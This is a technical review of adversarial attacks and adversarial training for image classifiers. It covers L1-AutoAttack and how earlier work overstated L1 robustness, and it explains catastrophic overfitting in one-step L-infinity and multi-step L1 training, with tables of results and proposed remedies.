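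Square Attack is a random search that proposes a square-shaped change at a random position and keeps it if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest-scoring other class. The original version, for L2 and L-infinity, clips each proposal to the valid range of pixel values. Clipping worked badly for L1, so Croce and Hein triple the size of each proposed change and then apply the exact projection, which makes the result sparser. The new version was stronger than the Pointwise Attack on all twelve networks.

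### The four parts of L1-AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test for L2 and L-infinity robustness. The L1 version also combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail to change its class. The table shows the robust accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 12 under each attack.

| Part | Effort per image | Network trained against L2 | Network of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng |
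|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 5 runs of 100 steps | 25.5 | 32.2 |
| L1-APGD with a targeted loss | 5 runs of 100 steps | 26.3 | 33.4 |
| FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | 30.3 | 78.6 |
| L1 Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 50.3 | 20.2 |
| All four together | | 24.0 | 16.9 |

The targeted loss pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. It compares differences between the network's class scores, so scaling up all the scores does not weaken the attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class.

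On most of the networks, the two versions of L1-APGD account for nearly all the successful attacks. The Square Attack is usually the weakest of the combined attacks, but it guards against gradient masking. On the network of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, robust accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under any single one, because different attacks succeed on different images.

### EAD, Brendel and Bethge, and ALMA

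Unlike PGD, three older attacks look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. The evaluator then checks whether that change fits within the radius.

EAD penalises both the L1 and the L2 size of the change to the image, and repeats its search nine times to find a good weight for the penalty. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the class boundary towards the original image. ALMA adjusts the weight on misclassification during a single run instead of repeating the search as EAD does.

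With more steps or restarts, EAD lowered the robust accuracy of the L2-trained network in the table above to 33.9%, ALMA to 32.4%, and the Brendel and Bethge attack to 24.2%. The last figure is nearly as low as L1-AutoAttack's 24.0%, but the Brendel and Bethge attack is slow. It took 3,612 seconds to run 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while L1-APGD took 254 seconds.

To check L1-AutoAttack, Croce and Hein pooled these three attacks with SLIDE and the Pointwise Attack, counting an image as broken if any of the five succeeded. The pool used more than twice as much computation as L1-AutoAttack and gave a lower robust accuracy on four of the twelve networks, by at most 0.7 percentage points. One of the four was the network trained with L1-APGD, which scored 59.7% under the pool and 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack. Croce and Hein think this network had slightly overfitted to the attack used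 to train it.

### How much earlier work had overstated robustness

Five of the twelve networks had published figures for L1 robustness. The table compares those figures with Croce and Hein's results at radius 12.

| Network | Published | SLIDE | EAD | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Tack and Hwang | 81.18 | 19.9 | 24.4 | 15.1 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 7.6 |
| Madaan, Shin and Hwang | 55.0 | 55.1 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
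| Maini and colleagues, average over attacks | 54.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, combined attack | 53.0 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 46.5 |

The two networks with the highest published figures turned out to be the least robust of the five. Both had been trained against L-infinity attacks, not L1. Kim, Tack and Hwang could not share their original network for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained a new one with the published code. The fall from 81.18% to 15.1% compares these two separately trained networks, but a gap of 66 points is far too large for retraining alone to explain.

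I would separate these two cases from the other three. SLIDE and EAD both predate the 2020 networks, and either one, run with a reasonable budget, would have exposed most of the overstatement. The original tests must have been much weaker than was already possible. For the other three networks, SLIDE gives roughly the published figure, and only stronger attacks found the remaining three to seven points of overstatement. Maini and colleagues' tests were about as strong as SLIDE, but their robustness figure was still too high.

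### Is L1-AutoAttack still the standard test?

L1-AutoAttack is still the usual reference, though newer attacks sometimes find more adversarial examples, and not every evaluation uses it. *S2O*, a 2026 defence paper, is typical of current practice in reporting AutoAttack results for all three norms, with an L1 radius of 12. Shirian and colleagues also use the official L1 version as their outside reference. It fooled an ordinary network on 98.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 4, compared with 96.2% for a single run of L1-APGD and 95.7% for FMN.

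*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of individual attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with 2,000 forward and backward passes per image for each. Attacks were scored on how close they came to the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image, and matching it on every image earned 100%. For L1 on CIFAR-10, a 2021 attack called PDPGD scored 93.2% and L1-APGD scored 90.9%. On ImageNet, L1-APGD scored 98% and PDPGD 97.3%, but L1-APGD took three times as long. No attack reached 100%, which supports using ensembles of attacks.

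The benchmark also shows how much an attack's score depends on its implementation and settings. The version of APGD in one popular library, ART, scored only 26% for L1 on CIFAR-10 because it restarts five times by default and ran out of passes before it could try smaller radii. The Brendel and Bethge attack, the strongest rival in Croce and Hein's tests, ranked among the five worst in this benchmark. Croce and Hein had supplied their own starting images after finding that the attack's standard starting procedure fails, while Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings. The benchmark leaves out black-box attacks, so a high score on a network with masked gradients shows only that an attack did well compared with other gradient-based ones.

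A single run of L1-APGD can still miss many adversarial images. Shirian and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier at radius 20 and succeeded on 63.5% of the images. When they added a rule that no value could change by more than 32/255, the success rate rose to 78.75%. The rule only removed options, so it could not have helped a perfect attack. The first run must therefore have missed adversarial versions of at least 15% of the images. Repeated runs find some of the adversarial images that a single run misses. On another ImageNet network, five runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%.

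Ensembles of newer attacks can also outperform L1-AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. On one CIFAR-10 network, its largest ensemble scored 98.54 and L1-AutoAttack scored 96.54, but on another network L1-AutoAttack scored higher, 99.32 to 98.86. Most differences were below two points, far smaller than the gaps that L1-AutoAttack exposed in 2021.

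Relying on one older attack is riskier. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses only EAD for L1 and applies it to networks trained against L-infinity attacks. On one such network, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 26.2% with EAD and 8.3% with L1-AutoAttack.

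## Why does training with a one-step attack suddenly fail?

One-step adversarial training often works for many epochs (passes through the training images) before catastrophic overfitting sets in. Within an epoch or less, the network loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, while its accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. Researchers first studied this collapse under L-infinity, and most of the evidence still comes from that setting, but L1 training can collapse even with several attack steps.

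### A run that collapses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8/255. At first FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD, with the average loss under PGD at most 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

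In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated this kind of run and saved the network every few batches. The collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86%, so even that attack missed the collapse. Someone who monitors only the loss, clean accuracy or accuracy under a weak attack will therefore miss it too.

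### How the loss surface bends

One-step training lowers the loss at a single point, the end of the full-length step. The network can do this by flattening the loss over the whole permitted set, which makes it truly robust. It can also curve the loss so that the loss rises partway along the step and comes back down by the end.

Suppose the loss at a distance of t/255 along the FGSM direction is 0.5 + 0.4t − 0.05t². It starts at 0.5, peaks at 1.3 when t is 4, and returns to 0.5 when t is 8. An FGSM step of 8/255 passes the peak and produces an image that is no harder than the original, so training on it no longer works as adversarial training. PGD finds the peak because it takes shorter steps.

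In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a collapsed network by varying the length of the FGSM step. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, which they call epsilon overfitting. On some images the loss is lower after the step than on the unaltered image, so accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

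$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(x,y),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\bigr)\right],\qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d.$$

The alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear within the radius, and is near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. In their FGSM run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, where they could find the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks.

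Pan's experiments help to explain why further training does not repair the damage. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse, and then took measurements along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness to PGD fell by 69–77%. The loss therefore does almost nothing to push the optimiser back toward the robust weights. This is a better explanation of why the collapse lasts than of why it starts.

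Other researchers describe the change in terms of what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to rely on a planted trigger pattern. Both accounts are compatible with a bent loss surface.

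### Random starts and shorter steps

The first widely used remedy was Wong and colleagues' random start. The attacker shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the radius, computes the gradient there, takes one step, and clips the total change back to the radius. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at radius 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.0% without the random start and 44.0% with it. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised robust accuracy to 46.1%, but at 16/255 it was 0.0% again.

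Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every final perturbation pushed to a corner of the permitted set. At a corner, each value changes by the full 8/255, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the training did not need perturbations from the interior of the set.

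They argue instead that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. Clipping often cancels part of the step, and for a step size α the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}r^2-\tfrac{1}{6}r^3},\qquad r=\alpha/\varepsilon .$$

For a step of 10/255 this gives about 7/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A step of 16/255, the setting that failed, gives the full 8/255 because clipping then moves every value to the edge of its range. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with one. Both figures come from runs stopped early, before any collapse.

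Random starts postponed the collapse but did not prevent it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, random starts extended the workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, in longer training at a fixed radius, they delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that random starts also help a network recover once a collapse has begun. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts collapsed several times but still produced a robust network when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

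### GradAlign, stronger noise and smaller steps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the bending directly by adding a term to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls below 1. With it, FGSM training stayed stable at radii up to 32/255 and in runs of 200 epochs. However, training took about three times as long as plain FGSM, because the penalty depends on a gradient and the trainer has to differentiate through that gradient to update the weights.

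N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs much less computation. It starts from stronger noise, typically up to twice the radius, takes a full-size step, and does not clip the result back to the radius. If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change per value is about 1.5ε. N-FGSM is therefore more stable than FGSM despite having a longer total perturbation, so perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the starting points are so scattered that no single bend in the loss can make the steps from all of them ineffective.

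Also in 2022, Huang and colleagues proposed using smaller steps for images with larger gradients. A large gradient suggests that the loss is changing quickly, so a fixed step is more likely to overshoot.

### Why L-infinity training collapses more readily than L2

Mehouachi and Jabari found that on CIFAR-10, one-step L-infinity training at radius 8/255 collapsed, while one-step L2 training at radius 32/255 did not. The gradient norm rose when the L-infinity run collapsed, but there was no such rise in the L2 run.

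However, the two radii are far from equivalent. An L2 radius of 32/255 is about a quarter of the usual L2 radius and about a fourteenth of the L2 length of a full FGSM step at 8/255. The L2 run may have been stable only because its steps were so short. The conference version of the work, Mehouachi and Jabari's *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, limits the observation to small perturbations.

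Their explanation is that collapse occurs when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values but the attack still changes every value by the same amount. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, a quantity borrowed from physics, where it gives the number of sites over which an electron is effectively spread. Their version is

$$PR_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

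If k entries of the gradient have equal size and the rest are zero, PR₁ is exactly k. For the earlier toy gradient (4, 3, −2, 1), PR₁ is 10²/30, or 3.3, so the gradient is spread over most of its four entries. For (4, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), it is 1.15. The cosine of the angle between the L2 and L-infinity steps is √(PR₁/d), so the steps are 24 degrees apart for the first gradient and 58 degrees apart for the second.

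In the training runs, the participation ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began, meaning that the gradients became more concentrated. This timing is consistent with concentrated gradients causing the collapse, but they could equally be a result of the loss surface already becoming more curved.

The remedy is to train with an Lp step that lies between the L2 and FGSM steps, but no fixed p worked everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training with p = 32 or higher gave good robustness at first but eventually collapsed, while training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but produced less robust models. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training already failed at p = 16. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image.

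1. Compute the gradient and its participation ratio.
2. Set a threshold τ, the smallest acceptable cosine between the L2 step and the step to be used.
3. Compute the entropy gap ΔH. Divide each absolute gradient entry by their sum to get shares ρᵢ. The gap is the plain average of −log ρᵢ minus the average weighted by the shares, and it is zero if all the entries are equal.
4. Find p from a first-order approximation to the cosine:

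$$q = 1+\frac{\tau\sqrt{d/PR_1}-1}{\Delta H},\qquad p=\frac{q}{q-1}.$$

In practice they set τ through a parameter β, the fraction by which to reduce the angle between the L2 and L-infinity steps. Setting β to 0 gives FGSM, and at β = 1 the target is the L2 step. They recommend values from 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows the calculation for both toy gradients, first with τ fixed at 0.929 and then with β = 0.1.

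| Gradient | PR₁ | Entropy gap | p with τ = 0.929 | p with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, −2, 1) | 3.3 | 0.23 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| (4, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.15 | 2.51 | 4.4 | 17.5 |

The concentrated gradient gets a much lower p with a fixed threshold, as intended, but a higher p with β, because the threshold drops as the angle widens and the large entropy gap then keeps q close to 1. Lowering p in the β version therefore requires a small entropy gap as well as a low participation ratio. Mehouachi and Jabari observed the gap shrinking as collapse began.

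Lowering p also shortens the step. With the radius fixed at 8/255, an Lp step that changes all 3,072 values equally moves each by 8/255 when p is infinite, by about 6.2/255 when p is 32, and by about 4.5/255 when p is 14. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the shorter step, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion also got a benefit from shortening the FGSM step. Comparing the method with FGSM steps of the same L2 length would help separate the effect of step length from any other effect of lowering p.

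For a large CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.4% with the adaptive method, 41.7% with N-FGSM, 35.8% with the random start and 0.0% with plain FGSM. The adaptive method does not yet extend to L1.

### SORA and the free curvature estimate

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, keeps the FGSM direction but adjusts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. The attack already computes the gradient g at its starting point. When the trainer updates the weights on the altered image, carrying the backward pass one layer further, to the pixels, gives a second gradient g′ at almost no extra cost. If v is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by the slope at its start, the step size is

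$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right),\qquad v=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

or simply α_max if v is 1 or more. In the toy loss above, the slope is 0.4 at the start and −0.4 after a step of 8/255, so v is −1. Taking α₀ as the step just used gives 4/255, exactly where the loss peaks. In practice Teymourian and colleagues fix α₀ at 0.02, about 5/255, and cap the step at twice the radius. At radius 8/255 the step therefore shrinks only when v is below about 0.68. They average v over earlier batches, and draw a separate step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*.

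The cosine between the two gradients, called PertAlign, also gives early warning of the failure. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

SORA's advantage is clearest on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step for all but a few early batches, so the adaptive rule rarely changed the step size. Teymourian and colleagues' tests on PathMNIST suggest that step length matters more than the varied perturbations they emphasize. Removing the step-size rule cut accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random sampling lowered it only to 45.4%.

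### How the remedies compare now

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares more than twenty fast training methods, using the same networks and training settings for each and no extra data. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at L-infinity radius 8/255, and training time on CIFAR-10 as a multiple of plain FGSM's. Mehouachi and Jabari added their own results under the same protocol.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time |
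|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 1.00 |
| Random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive norm | 46.8 | 24.3 | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 2.81 |
| Adaptive norm, noisy start and consistency term | 49.6 | 26.4 | 1.42 |
| LIET (2025) | 50.0 | 26.6 | 1.31 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 3.52 |

These figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so they can hide a later collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% because of this selection, and its training is still unstable. With β = 0.04, the adaptive norm on its own also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100, after the selected checkpoint.

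N-FGSM performs nearly as well as GradAlign and takes about a third of the time, but both perform worse than newer methods such as LIET. Many of the newer methods add a consistency term, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack step. Training can still collapse with this term. When Mehouachi and Jabari combined it with a noisy start and an ordinary FGSM step, one of three CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, while all three runs with the adaptive step were stable.

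Pan's method reaches 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on CIFAR-100, in about half the time of multi-step training. It penalises differences between the outputs on unaltered and altered images, and resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. No reset was triggered on CIFAR-100, so the penalties account for that result. Resetting does not fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

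## Why does L1 training fail even when the attack takes several steps?

Giving the attack more steps reliably prevents catastrophic overfitting in L-infinity training, but not in L1 training. Networks trained with ten or even fifty L1 attack steps per image have ended up with almost no robustness to L1 attacks.

### A network that resisted only its own attack

Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images from a 50-step L1 PGD attack, for comparison with their method of training against all three norms. Each step changed a random number of pixel values, from 5 to 20, by a total of 1. They then attacked 1,000 test images at radius 12, with ten restarts per attack. The table gives the accuracy of this network and two others from the same experiments.

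| | Trained against L1 | Trained against L2 | Trained against all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 73.3 | 90.2 | 81.1 |
| L1 PGD | 69.1 | 49.2 | 53.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 35.5 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Pointwise Attack | 8.4 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| All L1 attacks together | 7.9 | 46.6 | 53.0 |

The L1-trained network looks the most robust of the three under L1 PGD, but it is the weakest under both other attacks. Even salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen values black or white without using the gradient, cuts the network's accuracy by more than half.

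The network also shows signs of gradient masking. At an L-infinity radius of 0.03, its accuracy was 29.8% under Maini and colleagues' PGD attack and 0.6% under the PGD attack in Foolbox, a public attack library. Two versions of the same attack should give much closer results on a network with informative gradients. All these figures describe the final network, so we cannot tell from them whether it was robust earlier in training or never became robust.

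Croce and Hein describe a similar result in *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020). They report that the Brendel and Bethge attack reduced an L1-trained network's robust accuracy to less than half the value measured with L1 PGD. In both cases, the networks most robust to L1 attacks had been trained against several norms at once.

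But L1 training did not always fail. On MNIST, the L1-trained network of Maini and colleagues was 70.0% accurate under all L1 attacks at radius 10. Tramèr and Boneh had also trained a CIFAR-10 network against L1 attacks, and it reached a robust accuracy of 66.2% at radius 7.8. They measured this without restarts, so its true robust accuracy is probably lower, but the network had clearly not collapsed.

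### Ten steps of SLIDE

Croce and Hein tracked a collapse during training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network at radius 12 for 30 epochs, using ten steps of SLIDE that each changed 1% of the pixel values. Throughout training, they measured accuracy on training and test images under the same ten-step SLIDE and under a 100-step L1-APGD.

At first the network resisted both attacks. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD dropped to nearly zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. The network had learned to resist SLIDE, and that resistance carried over to new images but not to the stronger L1-APGD. Memorisation of the training images alone cannot explain the drop, because it appeared on those images as well as the test images. The one-step L-infinity runs of Andriushchenko and Flammarion failed in a similar way.

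When Croce and Hein had SLIDE change 5% of the values at each step instead of 1%, training no longer collapsed, but the final robust accuracy was only about 50%. Replacing SLIDE with ten steps of L1-APGD also kept training stable, and the network reached 59.7% robust accuracy under a pool of five other attacks. That network trained for 100 epochs, so longer training may account for part of its ten-point lead.

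Other groups, including Jiang and colleagues, have trained robust networks with L1-APGD. *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) reports 59.5% for a ResNet-18 and 61.6% for a larger network.

Attack strength does not explain which runs collapsed. When Croce and Hein tested SLIDE on twelve trained networks, it was usually strongest at the 1% setting, the setting that led to collapse. The 5% run was stable, even though they attribute its lower final accuracy to a weaker attack.

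SLIDE's projection error may also contribute to the collapse, but it probably doesn't explain why the network had almost no robustness. The error wastes much of the budget when a step changes fewer than about 50 values. A step changes 31 values at the 1% setting and about 154 at the 5% setting, so the error would mainly affect the 1% run, which is the one that collapsed. But training with an attack that falls short of the full radius should still produce a network that resists smaller changes, as training at a smaller radius does.

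### Too uniform or too sparse?

Croce and Hein say they have no final explanation, but they hypothesize that standard L1 PGD produces training images that all have roughly the same number of changed values, so the network never sees the rest of the permitted set. L1-APGD adjusts that number separately for each image, and in a ten-step attack it does so after every step.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to coordinate ascent, which changes only the values with the largest gradients. They argue that it is strongly biased towards sparse changes, and that a network may overfit to these and remain vulnerable to relatively dense ones.

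The two explanations overlap but lead to different predictions. If uniformity is the problem, training should risk failing whenever the number of changed values is fixed, and varying the number should help. If sparsity is the problem, training with a fixed but larger number should be safe, and varying the number while keeping it small should not help much. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 runs at radius 12.

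| Training attack | Steps | Values changed per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 PGD of Maini and colleagues | 50 | 5 to 20, at random | 7.9% |
| SLIDE at 1% | 10 | 31, fixed | near 0% |
| SLIDE at 5% | 10 | 154, fixed | about 50% |
| L1-APGD | 10 | 154 at first, then adjusted | about 60% |

The sparsity explanation fits all four runs. SLIDE at 5% is just as uniform as SLIDE at 1%, but it did not collapse. Maini and colleagues randomly varied the number of coordinates changed per step and took five times as many steps, and their network still failed. However, their range was narrow and entirely sparser than SLIDE's 1% setting, so they may not have varied the number enough to rule out the uniformity hypothesis.

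Their success on MNIST also fits this explanation. They used the same range of 5 to 20 values, but an MNIST image has only 784 values, so each step changed between 0.6% and 2.6% of the image, compared with between 0.2% and 0.7% on CIFAR-10. This is only weak support, because MNIST is a much easier dataset in other ways.

The best evidence for the uniformity hypothesis comes from Tramèr and Boneh. Croce and Hein report that Tramèr and Boneh also saw overfitting when they trained with a fixed number of changed values, and dealt with it by choosing the number at random and using 20 steps. But choosing from a range that extends well above 1% also makes many of the steps denser. Tramèr and Boneh also trained with a smaller radius and more steps than Croce and Hein did. To separate the two explanations, one would have to vary the number while keeping its average fixed, at around 1% in one run and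 around 5% in another.

Croce and Hein's tests of SLIDE on twelve finished networks contain a further clue, which their paper does not discuss. Four of the networks had trained on L1 attacks, either alone or together with other norms, and three of those four were most vulnerable when SLIDE changed 3% of the values per step. Of the other eight, seven were most vulnerable at 1% and one at 0.1%. The advantage of 3% over 1% was only about two points, and none of the L1-trained networks had collapsed. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if L1 training mainly removes weaknesses to sparse changes and leaves weaknesses to denser ones.

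### Sparse steps that did not lead to collapse

Sriramanan and colleagues showed that training with sparse steps does not always collapse. They tested two changes to one-step L1 training on CIFAR-10. One raised the radius gradually from 0 to 12 during training. The other added a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for altered and unaltered images, measured with the nuclear norm, a matrix norm.

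| | Fixed radius | Gradually increasing radius |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | collapsed early | collapsed later |
| Penalty | collapsed | stable, 55.9% robust accuracy |

The two changes prevented the collapse only when used together. The stable run used the boxed step described earlier, which changes about two dozen values at radius 12 and is sparser than SLIDE's 1% setting. Its result was less than four percentage points below the 59.5% that Sriramanan and colleagues report for ten-step L1-APGD.

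This rules out the strongest version of the coordinate-ascent explanation, that sparse steps alone are enough to cause collapse. Sparse steps may still make collapse likely unless something else in the training keeps the network's outputs smooth. The test is also imperfect because the published algorithm adds a small random change to every pixel value before it takes the sparse step, so the network did not train on purely sparse changes.

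A more direct test is to keep the L1 limit and replace the sparse step. Jiang and colleagues did this with Fast-EG-L1, a one-step method that follows the gradient across all the pixel values. They report no collapse and a robust accuracy of 50.3% at radius 12, but the method trains at twice the radius used for testing. When it trained at the test radius, its robust accuracy was 38.2%, so the denser step does not explain the whole result.

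### How can a denser change do more damage?

A network trained against a sparse attack can be vulnerable to denser ones, which seems strange. This could not happen if the loss were linear, because spreading the budget over more values than the box constraint requires could only reduce the increase in loss.

The failure must therefore come from how the loss curves. Suppose that changing any one pixel value by t raises the loss by t − t², and that the effects of different values add up. Every value starts with a gradient of 1, so under a linear approximation, a budget of 1 raises the loss by 1 however the attacker divides it. The actual increase is 0 if the attacker puts the whole budget into one value, and 1 − 1/n if they split it evenly among n values.

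| How the attacker spends a budget of 1 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| One value by 1 | 0 |
| Two values by 0.5 each | 0.5 |
| Four values by 0.25 each | 0.75 |
| Ten values by 0.1 each | 0.9 |

A large change to a single value goes past the point where the loss peaks and into the region where it falls, while small changes to many values stay where the loss is still rising. Training on sparse images can produce this shape because it lowers the loss only at the points that the attack reaches. The collapse of one-step L-infinity training involves the same kind of bend in the loss, but along a step that changes every value.

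An attack with several steps could avoid the bend by moving one value part of the way, then switching to other values once the slope had fallen. But it needs enough steps to reach them. SLIDE starts from the unaltered image, so ten steps can change at most 310 of the 3,072 values at the 1% setting, and at most half of them at 5%. A single step of L-infinity PGD changes nearly every value, and later steps can reverse any change that turned out badly. This is probably why extra steps protect L-infinity training better than L1 training.

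The evidence that collapsed networks fail because of denser changes is less direct than the explanation suggests. L1-APGD exposed the collapse of the SLIDE-trained network, but it starts with dense steps and ends with sparse ones, so we can't tell from its success which kind was responsible. The Pointwise Attack, which reduced the accuracy of Maini and colleagues' network to 8.4%, looks for changes to as few values as possible. That network was therefore vulnerable to sparse changes too, and its masked gradients had kept L1 PGD from finding them.

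Jiang and colleagues' account may therefore be too narrow. A collapsed network seems to resist the changes that its training attack finds but to be vulnerable to others, which may be denser, or equally sparse but in different places. The simplest check would be to attack a collapsed network with the L1 radius fixed at 12 while varying a separate limit on how many values the attack may change.

### The L1 set or the way of searching it?

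In the SLIDE experiments, Croce and Hein changed how the attack searches but kept the radius, dataset and number of steps the same. The network collapsed with only one of the searches, so the set of permitted changes is not enough on its own to cause a collapse.

Results from Maini and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their network trained on L2 attacks had a robust accuracy of 46.6% against L1 attacks, about six times that of the network trained only on L1 attacks. Networks of this kind can therefore resist L1 attacks at radius 12, but training against L1 PGD did not produce a network that does.

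Still, the L1 set makes a bad search more likely. The L-infinity recipe is to take the steepest step and then project. The steepest L1 step is sparse, so someone who copies this recipe ends up doing coordinate ascent unintentionally. The L1 set also includes everything from extreme changes to a dozen values to tiny changes to all of them, and a fixed rule for choosing which values to change will miss much of that range.

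One advantage of the L1 set is that it is convex, so an attacker can move in a straight line between any two permitted images without leaving the set. Small steps can therefore gradually turn a sparse change into a dense one. A limit on the number of changed pixels does not allow this. Zhong and colleagues, who study that limit, trace the collapse of one-step training to poorly chosen pixel locations, and find a more jagged loss surface under it than under L1, L2 or L-infinity. Both settings may suffer from a poor choice of which values to change, but this should be easier to correct under L1.

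### Why both L1 and L-infinity collapse more than L2

Jiang and colleagues find that L1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than L2 or L-infinity training. Mehouachi and Jabari found that one-step L-infinity training collapsed where L2 training did not, although their L2 radius was very small. If both findings hold, the risk is higher for L1 and L-infinity than for L2, which lies between them.

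This makes sense if the risk depends on how far the direction of the attack's step is from that of the gradient. Only the L2 step always points in the same direction as the gradient. The table shows the angle between the gradient and various steps for an image of 3,072 values, assuming that the gradient's entries follow a bell curve centred on zero and ignoring the box constraint.

| Values changed, all by the same amount | Angle from the gradient |
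|---|---|
| The one with the largest gradient | 86° |
| Top 1%, as in the SLIDE run that collapsed | 73° |
| Top 5%, as in the stable SLIDE run | 58° |
| Top 20% | 38° |
| All of them, as in FGSM | 37° |

For a gradient like this one, the angles and the risks follow the same order, with L2 lowest, L-infinity higher and sparse L1 steps highest. But a different gradient can change the order of the angles. If 31 entries were equal and all the others were tiny but not zero, SLIDE's 1% step would follow the gradient almost exactly, while the FGSM step would be about 84 degrees away from it.

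Adversarial training may push the gradient towards the shape against which its attack works worst. To a linear approximation, an L-infinity attack raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Training against it penalises that sum, which favours gradients concentrated in a few entries, and the sign step matches those poorly. An L1 attack raises the loss in proportion to the largest absolute entries. Training against it reduces those entries and favours gradients spread over many entries, which a sparse step matches poorly. An L2 attack avoids this problem because its step follows the gradient, whatever the gradient's shape.

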